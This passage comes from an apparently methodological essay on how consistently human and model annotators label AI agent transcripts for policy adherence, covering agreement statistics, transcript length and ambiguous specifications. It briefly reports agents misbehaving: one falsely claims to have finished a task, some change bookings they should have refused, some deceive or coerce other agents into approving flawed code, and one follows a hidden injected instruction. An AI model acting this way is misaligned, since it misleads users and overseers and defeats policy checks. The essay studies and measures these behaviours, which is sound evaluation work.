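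Review is still worth doing because it catches mistakes. To measure agreement as well, a project needs a second set of labels from someone who hasn't seen the first. The researchers must also calculate agreement before anyone discusses the differences, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, because annotators who have reached a consensus agree by definition.

### Agreement, accuracy and consistency

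Independent annotators can agree and still be wrong. In the airline run, two people who skipped the system prompt would both have marked the offer to upgrade a single flight as compliant. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, which encourage superficial judgments. People with the same training may also overlook the same problems.

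Agreement between two annotators limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree on a yes-or-no label that has a right answer, exactly one of them is right, so a pair with 94% agreement can average at most 97% accuracy. Agreement doesn't guarantee a useful minimum accuracy, because both annotators could be wrong on every item where they agree.

When violations are rare, disagreement between two annotators can be used to estimate roughly how many violations both missed. The pair in the first invented sample marked five violations each, with two in common. If every mark was correct and each annotator missed violations independently, the estimated total is 5 × 5 / 2, or about 12 (biologists estimate animal populations in the same way). The pair found eight different violations, so about four were probably missed by both. If the annotators tended to miss the same violations, the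 number is higher.

Measuring accuracy properly requires some transcripts whose answer is already known. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) mixed ten successful agent runs, as decoys, with 30 failed ones and gave them to an annotator who did not know the outcomes. The annotator avoided flagging the successful runs, which is useful evidence of accuracy even though the study had only one annotator and so could not measure agreement. For adherence, the decoys would have to be transcripts already checked against every relevant clause, because a successful run can still break a rule.

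Researchers sometimes treat the labels annotators agreed on as the truth when they score an LLM judge. *LPS-Bench* compared its judge with people only on the 210 runs where the two annotators agreed, and the judge matched them on 202 (96.2%). The six excluded runs were probably among the hardest. If the judge had got all six wrong, it would have scored 93.5%, so the effect of excluding them is small here, but it grows as human agreement falls.

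An annotator who labels the same transcript twice, some weeks apart, may give two different answers, and agreement between annotators doesn't measure this. Medical researchers often measure it separately. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* compares three readers' interpretations of scans of hip and knee replacements, and also compares first readings with second readings. The distinction would be useful for adherence labels. If annotators often contradict their own earlier answers, the problem is carelessness or a borderline case. If they repeat their answers but differ from each other, they are probably reading the clause differently, and training them to concentrate won't help. Second readings seem to be rare for agent runs, probably because few people want to pay for someone to read 156 steps twice.

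Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *CompOrca* ran its LLM judge five times on each answer. When all five passes called an answer non-compliant, the human labels still disagreed in 13.3% of cases. When only one pass did, people called the answer non-compliant 55.3% of the time, so the judge's majority verdict was wrong more often than not. Dropping the answers on which the five passes disagreed raised the judge's agreement with people from 83.3% to 92.0%, but only by removing difficult cases.

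### Agreeing on where the violation is

When annotators have to say where a violation occurred as well as choose a label, agreement depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose two people read a 156-step run and each marks three steps as violations, with none in common. They agree that the run contains a violation, and they agree on 150 of the 156 steps (96%) because neither of them marked those. But they agree on none of the individual violations, and kappa calculated over the steps is slightly below zero.

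James suggests F1 for marks of this kind. F1 is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks the two annotators made, so unmarked steps don't count. Here it is zero. If two of each annotator's three marks had matched, it would be 4/6, or 0.67.

Requiring an exact match can be too strict, since one annotator may mark a faulty command and another the output it produced on the next step. Researchers therefore often count two locations as matching if they are within a few steps of each other. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports matches that are exact, within one step and within three, so readers can see how much the match rate depends on the tolerance.

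Counting near misses as agreement is more generous when there are fewer positions to choose from. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students scored 100 responses from 1 to 5. They matched exactly on 56% and were within one point on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds.

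The same arithmetic applies to steps. Two random guesses fall within five steps of each other about 44% of the time in a 22-step run, but only 7% of the time in a 156-step run. People don't choose steps at random, and both may favour early ones, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher. Still, 50% agreement within five steps would be close to chance in the short run and well above it in the long one. Zhang and colleagues found 50% agreement within five steps on LongRCA Bench, compared with 40% for exact matches, so relatively few of the disagreements were within five steps.

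The same tolerance can also cover different amounts of activity in different datasets. A tolerance of five steps covers little more than one action in the travel-planning run where one output was logged as five steps, but it covers five actions in a dataset that logs each output as one step.

Marking stretches of a conversation raises the same difficulty. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) used simulations to show that chance agreement depends on the length of the text and the number and length of the marked stretches. If two people each mark ten consecutive turns at random as the point where a model drifted, their choices overlap about 52% of the time in a 40-turn conversation and 5% of the time in a 400-turn one. An overlap is therefore much better evidence of real agreement in the longer conversation, and comparing raw overlap rates would make annotators of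 long transcripts look worse than they are.

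## Whether agreement falls as transcripts get longer

Two annotators will probably agree less often about a 200-turn conversation than about a 20-turn one, because the longer transcript has more borderline moments and more places where one of them can make a mistake. The text that makes a turn a violation may also be much further from that turn. Published agreement figures tend to be lowest for the longest agent runs, but the studies behind these figures also differ in their tasks, labels and annotators, and nobody seems to have varied length alone.

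### More places to slip

Suppose two annotators read every turn of a conversation that contains no violations. Each wrongly flags 0.1% of turns, independently of the other, and fails the conversation after flagging anything at all. An annotator then passes an episode of n turns with probability q = 0.999ⁿ. The two agree if both pass it or both fail it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

In a 20-turn episode, q, the chance that an annotator correctly passes a clean episode, is 0.98, and two annotators agree on the verdict about 96% of the time. At 200 turns, q is 0.82 and they agree about 70% of the time. The annotators are just as accurate on each turn as before, and still agree on any single turn 99.8% of the time, but one mistake on any turn is enough to change the verdict on the whole episode. Agreement falls to a minimum of 50% at about 700 turns, then rises because both annotators wrongly fail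 more and more of the same clean episodes.

If every episode is clean, the only flags are independent mistakes, so kappa is zero at every length. To show how kappa changes with length, the next table adds episodes with a single violation, which each annotator catches 90% of the time.

| | 20 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on clean episodes | 96% | 70% |
| Kappa if half the episodes contain a violation | 0.78 | 0.55 |
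| Kappa if one episode in ten does | 0.73 | 0.26 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to adherence because violations are often rare. At 200 turns, each annotator wrongly fails 18% of the clean episodes, and clean episodes outnumber those with a violation nine to one. Nearly two-thirds of the episodes an annotator fails are therefore clean.

These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because annotators' mistakes aren't independent. Some compliant turns look suspicious to everyone, and if two people wrongly flag the same turns, they agree perfectly however long the transcript is. Violations also tend to recur in long transcripts. In the airline run, the forbidden single-flight upgrade comes up at steps 25, 27 and 31. An annotator with a 60% chance of noticing it each time would have a 94% chance of noticing it at least once.

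However, an error rate of 0.1% per turn may be far too low. In the pilot study by Qi and colleagues, the kappa of 0.54 implies that any two annotators disagreed on roughly one step in five. At that rate, two people would almost never mark exactly the same steps in a long run. But the annotators in the pilot were looking for mistakes of every kind, and breaches of a single written clause should be rarer and easier to recognise.

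### Borderline moments and distant evidence

Annotators would correct a slip on a second look, but careful annotators can disagree about borderline moments however often they reread them. Qi and colleagues found that longer failed runs contain more errors on average. Each extra error is another point where annotators may disagree about whether a fault is serious or trivial.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, gives an example of how this lowers agreement. Four experts labelled the same runs for several kinds of problem. They agreed least, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398, when they had to find every fabricated value in long transcripts. The paper attributes this to differences in where each expert sets the threshold for the label, which they must apply again and again in a transcript full of values. The experts' majority vote matched an automated judge much better,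 with a kappa of 0.707, as one would expect if voting evens out individual thresholds. The paper explains well why the label is hard, but this evidence doesn't compare long transcripts with short ones.

A 223-step travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, a collection of failed runs by Zhang and colleagues, shows how far a mistake can be from the evidence against it. A traveller wants three days in Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 74, while noting possible places to stay, an agent records an apartment as costing $317 for two nights, when $317 is the price per night. A planning agent builds the rest of the budget on that figure, and a checking agent approves it. A manager agent later corrects an unrelated $100 error in the food and activities budget but doesn't correct the lodging price. The final itinerary, at step 220, names the apartment without giving a price. With flights at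 $596 and two nights' lodging at $634, the trip costs $1,230 before food, which is already over the traveller's limit.

Someone reading the end of this run sees a tidy plan, and the manager's correction makes the budget look well checked. To find the fault, they have to go back almost 150 steps and know that prices in this test are nightly, which the agent's search results didn't show.

Gaps like this are common. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error, and more than 100 steps follow it in 28.4% of runs. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failures by agents that operate a desktop computer. In 78.1% of cases, the error became visible three or more steps after the agent made it, and the median delay was 17 steps. One agent, asked to repeat a user's usual restaurant order, failed to open the order history at step 3. The error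 became visible at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

In a longer transcript, a violation can be farther from the evidence needed to recognize it, but it doesn't have to be. Even in a 200-turn conversation, a violation can be right next to the message that makes it one. And if the only distant evidence is the specification clause, an annotator can keep the clause open beside the transcript.

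### Runs of 29, 120 and 156 steps

The most direct comparison of shorter and longer runs comes from TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs that Qi and colleagues labelled. Three people from a pool of 20 independently named the critical error step in each run, using the same guideline for every run. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on the airline and retail runs, which average 29 steps, and 0.67 on the coding runs, which average 120 steps.

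The true gap is probably wider. The annotators labelled 110 coding runs, but on 24 of them no two chose the same step. Qi and colleagues dropped those runs and calculated agreement on the other 86. Pairwise agreement on these can't fall below 33%, because at least one of the three pairs of annotators agrees on every run.

Reported pairwise agreement on the 86 runs was 66.7%. With three annotators per run, that means all three agreed on about 43 runs and exactly two agreed on the other 43. Including the 24 excluded runs, on which no two annotators agreed, lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%. Kappa would be about as low, since two people rarely pick the same step out of 120 by chance. Qi and colleagues describe no similar exclusion for the customer-service runs, where pairwise agreement was 91.2%.

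A benchmark needs one reference answer per run, so dropping disputed runs makes sense, but the published agreement then describes only the runs on which people could agree. The filter removed 22% of the coding runs and so hid part of any decline in agreement on longer runs. A developer who discarded disputed transcripts before reporting agreement on adherence would have the same problem, and would probably lose some of the most informative cases.

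Even the wider gap doesn't isolate length, because the two sets differ in other ways:

- The coding runs require an annotator to understand an unfamiliar program, whereas the customer-service runs require only an airline's or shop's policy.
- Different AI models produced the two sets of runs.
- For the customer-service runs, the annotators saw which required changes to the database the agent had failed to make. For the coding runs they saw the failing tests, which probably point less directly to the mistake.
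- The machine-proposed labels that annotators consulted matched the final answer more often on the customer-service runs (53% to 77%, depending on the model) than on the coding runs (31% to 56%).

Agreement on the phase of the agent's work in which the error occurred also fell, from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.42. Annotators who blame different steps will often name different phases too, so this drop may only repeat the disagreement about the step. Otherwise, it could suggest that coding itself is harder to judge, since naming a phase doesn't require a search through the whole run.

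The runs in LongRCA Bench are longer still, at 156 steps on average, and agreement is lower. Zhang and colleagues had 22 graduate students in computer science label them, after a calibration round on 100 other runs. Each annotator named the step that introduced the decisive error and the role, or member of the agent team, responsible for it. Most runs had one annotator, but 294 had two or three, which gives 310 pairs of labels.

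| | Calibration round | Main round |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of labels | 296 | 310 |
| Same role | 53.7% | 66.1% |
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| Median distance between the two steps | 17.5 | 5 |

Some of the 66.1% agreement on the role is due to chance, because some runs involve only two roles and one role is often blamed for most of the failures. If the 294 runs have the same mix of tasks and culprits as the whole benchmark, two annotators would match on the role about 30% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.5.

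When two annotators blamed the same role, they chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different roles, they chose the same step only 3.8% of the time and were typically 42 steps apart. The annotators in these pairs seem to have explained the failure differently. In the travel-planning run, one person might blame the agent that misread the price and another the checker that approved it. The rules of LongRCA Bench favour blaming the agent that introduced the error, but an annotator has to trace the price back to step 74 to apply them. The low agreement therefore seems to come more from distant evidence and competing candidates than from momentary slips.

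The calibration round shows how much agreement can change even when the definitions don't. Between rounds, the annotators improved how they navigated the histories, searched for causes and recorded evidence, but they kept the same definition of the decisive error and the same rules for choosing it. Agreement on which step contained that error rose from about 25% to 40%. Some of the gain may come from easier material, because the two rounds used different runs. Still, a 16-point gain suggests that agreement on long runs depends heavily on how people work through them.

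Zhang and colleagues report how accurately automated methods find the same step in runs of different lengths, but they don't break down human agreement this way. Their own method found the step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps and in 18.5% of runs with 64 to 129. Its accuracy didn't fall further on runs longer than that, and was 23.6% on runs with 221 steps or more. A simpler method, which gives a model the whole log at once, fell from 21.4% on the shortest runs to 1.9% on the longest. The mix of tasks also changes from one length group to the next.

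Comparisons within a single kind of task are more informative. On the travel-planning tasks and a set of service tasks, all six methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. On the coding and web tasks, the pattern varied by method. These results are some evidence that length itself affects performance, at least for machines. However, the methods are scored against human labels, so their scores could also fall because the labels on longer runs are worse.

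### Low agreement on short transcripts

Short transcripts can produce low agreement too. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Inter-Agent Influence* whether one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another, for example into approving code with a known security flaw. They recruited 247 Prolific annotators to check an automated scorer on 300 transcripts selected to cover different settings and lengths. Two people rated each of 53 transcripts.

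The annotators first answered up to four yes-or-no questions from their own reading, such as whether an agent had made a threat. Pairs agreed on 68% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.27. They then judged whether the scorer had correctly classified each statement it flagged. Pairs agreed on 76% of these judgments, but kappa was only 0.14 because most annotators accepted most of the classifications.

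Answering these questions resembles adherence labeling more than diagnosing a failure does, because the annotator compares an agent's conduct with a written definition. The conversations also had few turns, at most eight in three of the settings and 12 in the fourth, though some were wordy enough to take 40 minutes to annotate.

Smith and colleagues selected transcripts partly by length but report agreement only by question and by type of finding. A breakdown by length would be very imprecise anyway, because the 53 transcripts produced only 198 pairs of answers to the yes-or-no questions. Splitting those into three length groups would leave about 66 pairs in each, and each group's agreement rate would have a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points.

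Agreement differed widely between questions, even on roughly the same material. Kappa was 0.39 for whether an agent had made a threat but 0.08 for whether it had refused an instruction. Smith and colleagues read 48 cases in which annotators had rejected the scorer's answer and attributed most of them to ambiguous wording in the rubric, which shorter transcripts wouldn't fix.

Agreement on *SpecEval*'s single replies was low, with kappa close to zero for two of the three pairs. This also suggests that a short transcript doesn't help much if people disagree about what the question means.

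### High agreement on fairly long runs

Several studies report much higher agreement on runs of 40 steps or more. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled each of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Their labels included the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also studied coding agents. Two annotators labeled a random 15% of its runs, with a kappa of 0.73 for the step that set off the failure.

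Since these labels are similar to those in TrajErrBench and LongRCA Bench, it is reasonable to put the figures side by side.

| Runs | Average steps | Agreement on the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Qi and colleagues | 29 | Kappa 0.91 |
| Coding, Li and colleagues | 20 to 44, by agent framework | Kappa 0.73 |
| Coding, Zhao and colleagues | 42 | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 (range over several labels) |
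| Coding, Qi and colleagues | 120 | Kappa 0.67 after filtering; about 52% raw agreement before |
| Five kinds of task, Zhang and colleagues | 156 | 40% raw agreement |

Agreement is lower in both collections that average more than 100 steps than in any of the three that average fewer than 50. The table also makes it less likely that code, rather than length, explains the low agreement on the 120-step runs, because the shorter coding runs don't have low agreement.

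But the studies differ in more than transcript length. In *CodeTracer*, the annotators were the paper's own authors. They had a correct solution for each task and could run the code to check doubtful cases. Each annotator handled all the runs on a given task, up to 15, and so came to know it well. They also worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem. This search is much more structured than reading 156 steps from the beginning, and two people who follow the same chain of causes should often end up at the same step.

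In *Failure as a Process*, both annotators reviewed a draft written by the same model, which may have made their answers more similar. The location of the errors probably also raised agreement. Half of the failed runs had already gone wrong by step 7, so anyone reading from the start soon reached the decisive error, even if they had to read on to confirm it. In LongRCA Bench, the decisive error comes about halfway through a run on average, after dozens of steps that an annotator has to rule out. Agreement may depend more on the number of plausible candidates before the error than on the transcript's total length.

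Annotators in all five collections knew that the runs had failed, so knowing the outcome can't explain the differences in the table, though it surely makes the search easier. Machine drafts can't explain everything either, because the annotators of the 120-step coding runs had proposals from three models and still chose three different steps on 24 runs.

Filtering also affects these figures, though less directly than in TrajErrBench. Li and colleagues kept 3,326 of 7,936 runs. They removed 1,425 that had timed out, which were probably among the longest, along with incomplete runs, runs with faulty set-ups and successful runs of fewer than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 of 240 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations of model and agent software. Neither team filtered by whether annotators agreed, so the filtering doesn't automatically raise agreement. But it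 does leave cleaner records than a sample of everyday use, in which transcripts may break off halfway or contain software faults.

*CUA-Recovery* seems to be the strongest counterexample to a decline, since its agents could take up to 150 steps. Hu and colleagues had a second annotator independently label 30% of the runs by three of the agents, and report kappas of 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88. However, these kappas are for a different label, which records whether the whole run met every item on a list of requirements. The annotators also marked the step that caused each failure, but the paper doesn't report agreement on that, so its kappas can't be compared with the figures in the table.

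Annotators can agree more easily on the outcome for two reasons. Many of the requirements concern the final result, such as whether an order went through, so annotators can check them without following every step. They can also agree that a run failed while disagreeing about why. That matters here because, based on the agreement and kappa figures, the annotators passed only about 11% of one agent's runs and 5% of another's. They passed about 38% of the third agent's runs, which had the lowest raw agreement, at 89.2% compared with about 98% for the other two.

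Some studies ask the same people several questions about the same runs, so length can't explain why agreement differs between the questions. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers labelled 185 runs by agents that operate a computer. They agreed 87.6% of the time on whether any of the labels applied, with a kappa of 0.75, but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of runs. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's final answer an average of 84.7% of the time on where the risk came from, and equally often on what harm resulted. They matched it only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

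Asking for more detail therefore lowered agreement by 17 to 24 percentage points, with no change in transcript length. Narrower questions can raise agreement. In *Counsel* (2026), people assessed a model's critiques of agent runs instead of writing their own, and reached an alpha of about 0.78.

These studies show that people agree less often on the decisive step in the collections with the longest runs, but length may not be the cause, because task, method and the position of the error also differ between collections. For adherence labels, there isn't enough data to show even a correlation. The best figure for adherence to a written behavioural policy, the kappa of 0.73 in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, comes from conversations of at most seven turns, and there is no matching figure for long ones. The per-turn model is a good reason to expect agreement on whole-episode verdicts to fall with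 length, but this has not yet been confirmed.

### An experiment that varies only length

The closest existing evidence comes from machine translation. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) used scores that people gave to translated documents in two annual competitions to compare agreement on shorter and longer documents. The task and the label were the same throughout. Agreement fell as documents got longer in the 2020 competition, but levelled off for the longest documents in the 2019 competition. In both competitions, people agreed less on a single score for the whole document than on the average of their scores for its segments.

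That last result suggests that judging smaller pieces helps. But the documents came in their natural lengths, so the longer ones may also have covered harder material. Annotators can also usually judge a translated sentence by looking at its source sentence and the text nearby, whereas a violation in a transcript may depend on something 150 steps earlier.

For transcripts, a proper test would keep the task, the clause and the correct label the same and change only the length. Researchers could start with a few hundred 20-turn conversations in which they already know whether the model broke the clause, then lengthen these to 60 and 200 turns by inserting compliant turns from other conversations about the same task. They could also shorten long transcripts, as long as they kept the violation and everything a reader needs to recognise it. Two people would label each version independently, without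 knowing whether it contained a violation, and nobody would see two versions of the same conversation.

Researchers need to check the inserted turns carefully. Annotators can skim obviously irrelevant filler, which would make length appear not to reduce agreement, while turns with doubtful passages would add borderline cases as well as length. As a second comparison, researchers could insert bland turns in some versions and doubtful ones in others.

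The position of the inserted turns also matters. Placing them between a violation and the evidence needed to identify it increases the distance between the two. Placing the same turns at the end leaves that distance unchanged but still gives annotators more chances to make mistakes. If agreement falls only when the evidence is further away, annotators need better ways to find it. If agreement falls equally in both cases, checking every flagged turn a second time would probably help more.

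Annotators should mark individual turns as well as give a verdict on the episode. We could then use the formula above, with their rate of wrong flags per turn in the short versions, to predict how far agreement should fall in the long ones. A steeper fall would mean that people judge each turn less well in a long transcript, besides having more turns to judge.

The experiment would need about 200 episodes at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%. If a 200-turn episode took as long to annotate as a LongRCA Bench run, two annotators would need a combined 200 hours or more for the longest versions alone, which may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment.

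An easier first step would be to reanalyse the 310 pairs of labels from LongRCA Bench by length, separately for each kind of task. Travel planning makes up 60% of the benchmark, so perhaps 180 of the pairs concern that task. The longer runs might still be harder for reasons other than length, but the label, the instructions and the pool of annotators would be the same.

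## Disagreement that comes from the specification

Two people can read the same turns with equal care and still give different adherence labels because they interpret a clause differently. This looks the same as carelessness in a kappa table, since either one adds one disagreement to the count. In the airline run, a careless annotator might pass the single-flight upgrade at step 25 because they skimmed the system prompt and never saw the cabin clause. But when a customer upgrades from basic economy and then changes the flight, two annotators may both know the two relevant clauses and still disagree about whether the ban on changing basic economy flights applies after the upgrade.

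*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates errors, where an annotator didn't follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label. Closer reading would fix errors but not ambiguity. The paper cites a finding that annotation managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is unclear. If a manager responds by retraining everyone, the annotators may become more careful but disagree just as often.

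### Exchanging the evidence

Once the original agreement is on record, a practical test is to show each annotator the turns and clauses the other cited, then ask both to label the item again.

| After the exchange | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One annotator changes their label | That annotator missed the evidence |
| Both change their labels | Each missed something |
| Neither changes, and they describe the events differently | They disagree about what happened |
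| Neither changes, and they describe the events the same way | They read the clause differently |

Showing the cabin clause to the annotator who skimmed the system prompt would probably settle the first case at once. In the basic economy case, both annotators have already cited the same two clauses, so showing each the other's evidence changes nothing. This test only works if annotators cite evidence with their original labels.

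The closest published version of this test is in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), which studies toxic language on Reddit. Three annotators returned to 47 English comments with access to one another's answers. They first corrected their own mistakes, then classified the remaining disagreements. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, and mistakes explained the disagreement on only 2% to 21%. More often, they accepted that the other answers were also correct, or at least rested on a valid reading. For most questions, they fundamentally rejected a colleague's interpretation on no more than 9% of comments. The threads were short, so evidence was easy to find, and mistakes probably explain a larger share of disagreements about a 200-turn transcript.

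Annotators may also change a label out of deference. A project could estimate how often this happens by occasionally sending them a passage irrelevant to the clause and counting how many change their label anyway.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Instead of asking annotators to explain themselves, they inferred each annotator's rules from the labels of 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough. Clearer task instructions would help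 with the first problem, but the second needs a decision about the policy. The method is clever but unrealistic for long transcripts, because labeling 350 of them at 30 to 40 minutes each would take one person about 200 hours.

Labeling the same transcript twice is less useful than it seems for finding disagreements that come from the specification. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had an LLM judge assess τ²-Bench episodes twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. This consistency isn't evidence of a different reading of the specification, because the judge's verdict and the benchmark's check were based on different evidence. In 11 episodes the agent had changed a booking or order when it should have refused, and the judge passed at least ten of them even when given the policy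 or the full transcript. Human annotators could make the same mistake, so pointing them to the exact step is better than sending them the whole record again.

### Three models judging one specification

The most direct evidence of interpretive disagreement about a developer's specification comes from models rather than people. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Three LLM judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received OpenAI's full Model Spec, a prompt and a reply from an OpenAI model, and marked the reply as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

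Across 5,000 replies, the judges' Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Lopsided labels can't explain this figure, because the judges flagged an average of 40% of replies as non-compliant or ambiguous. At that rate, chance agreement would be about 52%, and their actual pairwise agreement averaged 72%.

The judges also differed in which replies they flagged, not just in how many. Claude flagged 48.1% of replies and o3 flagged 35.5%, but they disagreed on 32.5%. Therefore, Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22.5% of all replies, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10%.

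The researchers report that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the Spec rather than oversight. In one convincing example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model outlined the other subjects. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, but Claude flagged it because omitting two well-established theories conflicted with the Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both judges had noticed the omission, so pointing it out again would not resolve the disagreement.

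The cause of the disagreement is less clear in another example. A user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the model explained a simplified version. o3 flagged the reply for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. Claude passed it because the reply didn't reveal any bank's actual algorithm. The published part of Claude's explanation doesn't mention the clause on regulated advice, so Claude may have overlooked it. An exchange of evidence could have shown whether it had.

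The division of disagreements into differences of interpretation and oversights therefore looks plausible but not certain, especially since models' explanations, like people's, may not reflect how they reached a verdict. The prompts were designed to create conflicts, so ordinary conversations should produce fewer disagreements of this kind. Oversights probably account for a larger share of disagreements among human annotators, who don't reread the whole specification before each label.

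### When the letter and the spirit diverge

Judges can agree unanimously even when a clause is unclear. In SpecEval's swimming pool case, all three judges marked the CPR instructions as violations, but a thoughtful human annotator would find the case much harder to judge.

The clause requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but only with a disclaimer and generic advice, and without being prescriptive about the solution. GPT-4.1's reply gave detailed instructions for rescue breaths and compressions. An annotator who follows the letter of the clause would mark this as a violation, while one who follows its spirit would mark it as compliant because it might keep someone alive. Even annotators who read the clause literally might disagree about whether the reply's opening warning, that it was no substitute for professional medical help, counts as the required disclaimer. Annotators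 can disagree in these ways without any of them having missed anything.

Ahmed and colleagues told their human annotators to go only by the statement. That instruction should raise agreement by getting people to apply the literal wording, but in this case they would agree on a verdict that the researchers themselves consider wrong. A better form might ask separately whether the reply breaks the statement's wording and whether it defeats the statement's purpose. If the answers differ, the case should go to whoever maintains the specification. The annotator shouldn't have to choose between a literal label and a sensible one, because people who later use the label can't tell from a single verdict that a choice was made.

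### Clear events and unclear categories

Annotators can also agree that an agent did something wrong but disagree about what to call it. The students who labelled unsafe runs for *ATBench* matched its audited labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time on the failure mode (how the agent went wrong).

The failure-mode categories have closely related meanings. In one of the benchmark's examples, a hidden instruction leads an agent to post a social media summary to a Discord channel without verifying it. An annotator could reasonably call this acting without confirmation, failing to validate a tool's output, leaving out a required step or giving unverified information. Under the guideline, annotators choose the one label most central to the chain of events, so two people who understand the run the same way can still choose different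 labels. Allowing several labels would remove some of that disagreement but make the benchmark less tidy.

An earlier audit of the benchmark's labels largely missed this difficulty. Reviewers who could see the proposed labels corrected 64 risk sources and 67 failure modes, each about 13% of the unsafe runs. People who labelled from scratch disagreed with the final labels 15% of the time on risk source and 33% of the time on failure mode. The reviewers probably accepted many failure modes that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

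People can disagree about quality even when there is little to read. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Five annotators compared each model-generated turn with the scriptwriter's version for content and style, and judged whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the data points, and the average kappa was 0.33.

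The annotators had to read only 560 characters of conversation history on average, so missed evidence can't explain much of their disagreement. Their instructions left much to personal judgment. For example, they could reject a reply as "excessively wordy" but had to decide for themselves how many words were too many. Full agreement among five people is also a demanding standard. If each independently gave the more common of two answers 76% of the time, all five would agree on only about 25% of items.

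Specific rules can produce far better agreement. For *PROBE* (2026), two annotators checked 208 instances of four policies in 85 agent episodes and disagreed on one. Both were members of the research team, which surely helped, because they probably already shared an understanding of the policies. Recruits who have only the written text may not agree as often.

### Questions that build up over a long transcript

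In a long transcript, a later turn can make a clear clause ambiguous. Suppose that at turn 5 a user tells an agent never to email anyone without asking. At turn 60 the user writes, "Just get the invitations out, I'm in meetings all day." At turn 90 the agent emails a caterer about the menu. Two annotators who can see all three turns may still disagree about whether turn 60 lifted the restriction for the whole event or only for the invitations.

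Each new instruction may conflict with any earlier one, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of instructions. Five instructions make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190, though most pairs won't conflict.

A similar question is how far a user's consent extends. Suppose a user approves the deletion of 12 old files, but the folder holds 15 by the time the agent acts an hour later. The annotator has to decide whether the approval covers the three new ones. ATBench includes long runs in which a permission or piece of information from an early stage becomes dangerous later. The agent relies on it in the unsafe versions and checks or refuses in the safe ones. The people who built those runs decided in advance which behaviour was safe, but in a real conversation the annotator has to work out how long a permission lasts, and the specification may not help.

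Operators' policies have the same problem when an agent applies several rules in sequence. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* identifies 17 points in τ²-Bench's airline and retail policies where the text supports more than one course of action. At some of these points, each rule is clear on its own, but the policy doesn't specify whether the rules can be combined. For example, the airline policy forbids changing a flight's destination but doesn't specify whether an agent may cancel the booking and make a new one. The retail policy allows certain changes "once per order" without specifying whether a failed attempt counts.

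The gaps in the retail rules caused no trouble because the shop's software blocks further changes after the first successful one. The airline's software doesn't check whether a customer is eligible for cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to interpret those rules and the annotator has to judge its interpretation. Anyone preparing a long annotation project could therefore start with the rules that software doesn't enforce.

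No study seems to have measured how many interpretive questions each extra turn adds. A long transcript in which the user asks for one thing throughout may raise very few.

### Ways to resolve disagreement

If the clause is unclear, rewriting it, or the guideline that explains it, after a calibration round is the most lasting remedy. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which studies how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, argues that clearer instructions can fix disagreements caused by underspecified guidelines. A rewritten rule also applies to every later case. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, instead repaired individual tasks. Two of the repaired tasks depend on the basic economy question, but one allows the request and the other refuses it. The policy is still as unclear as it was before the repairs.

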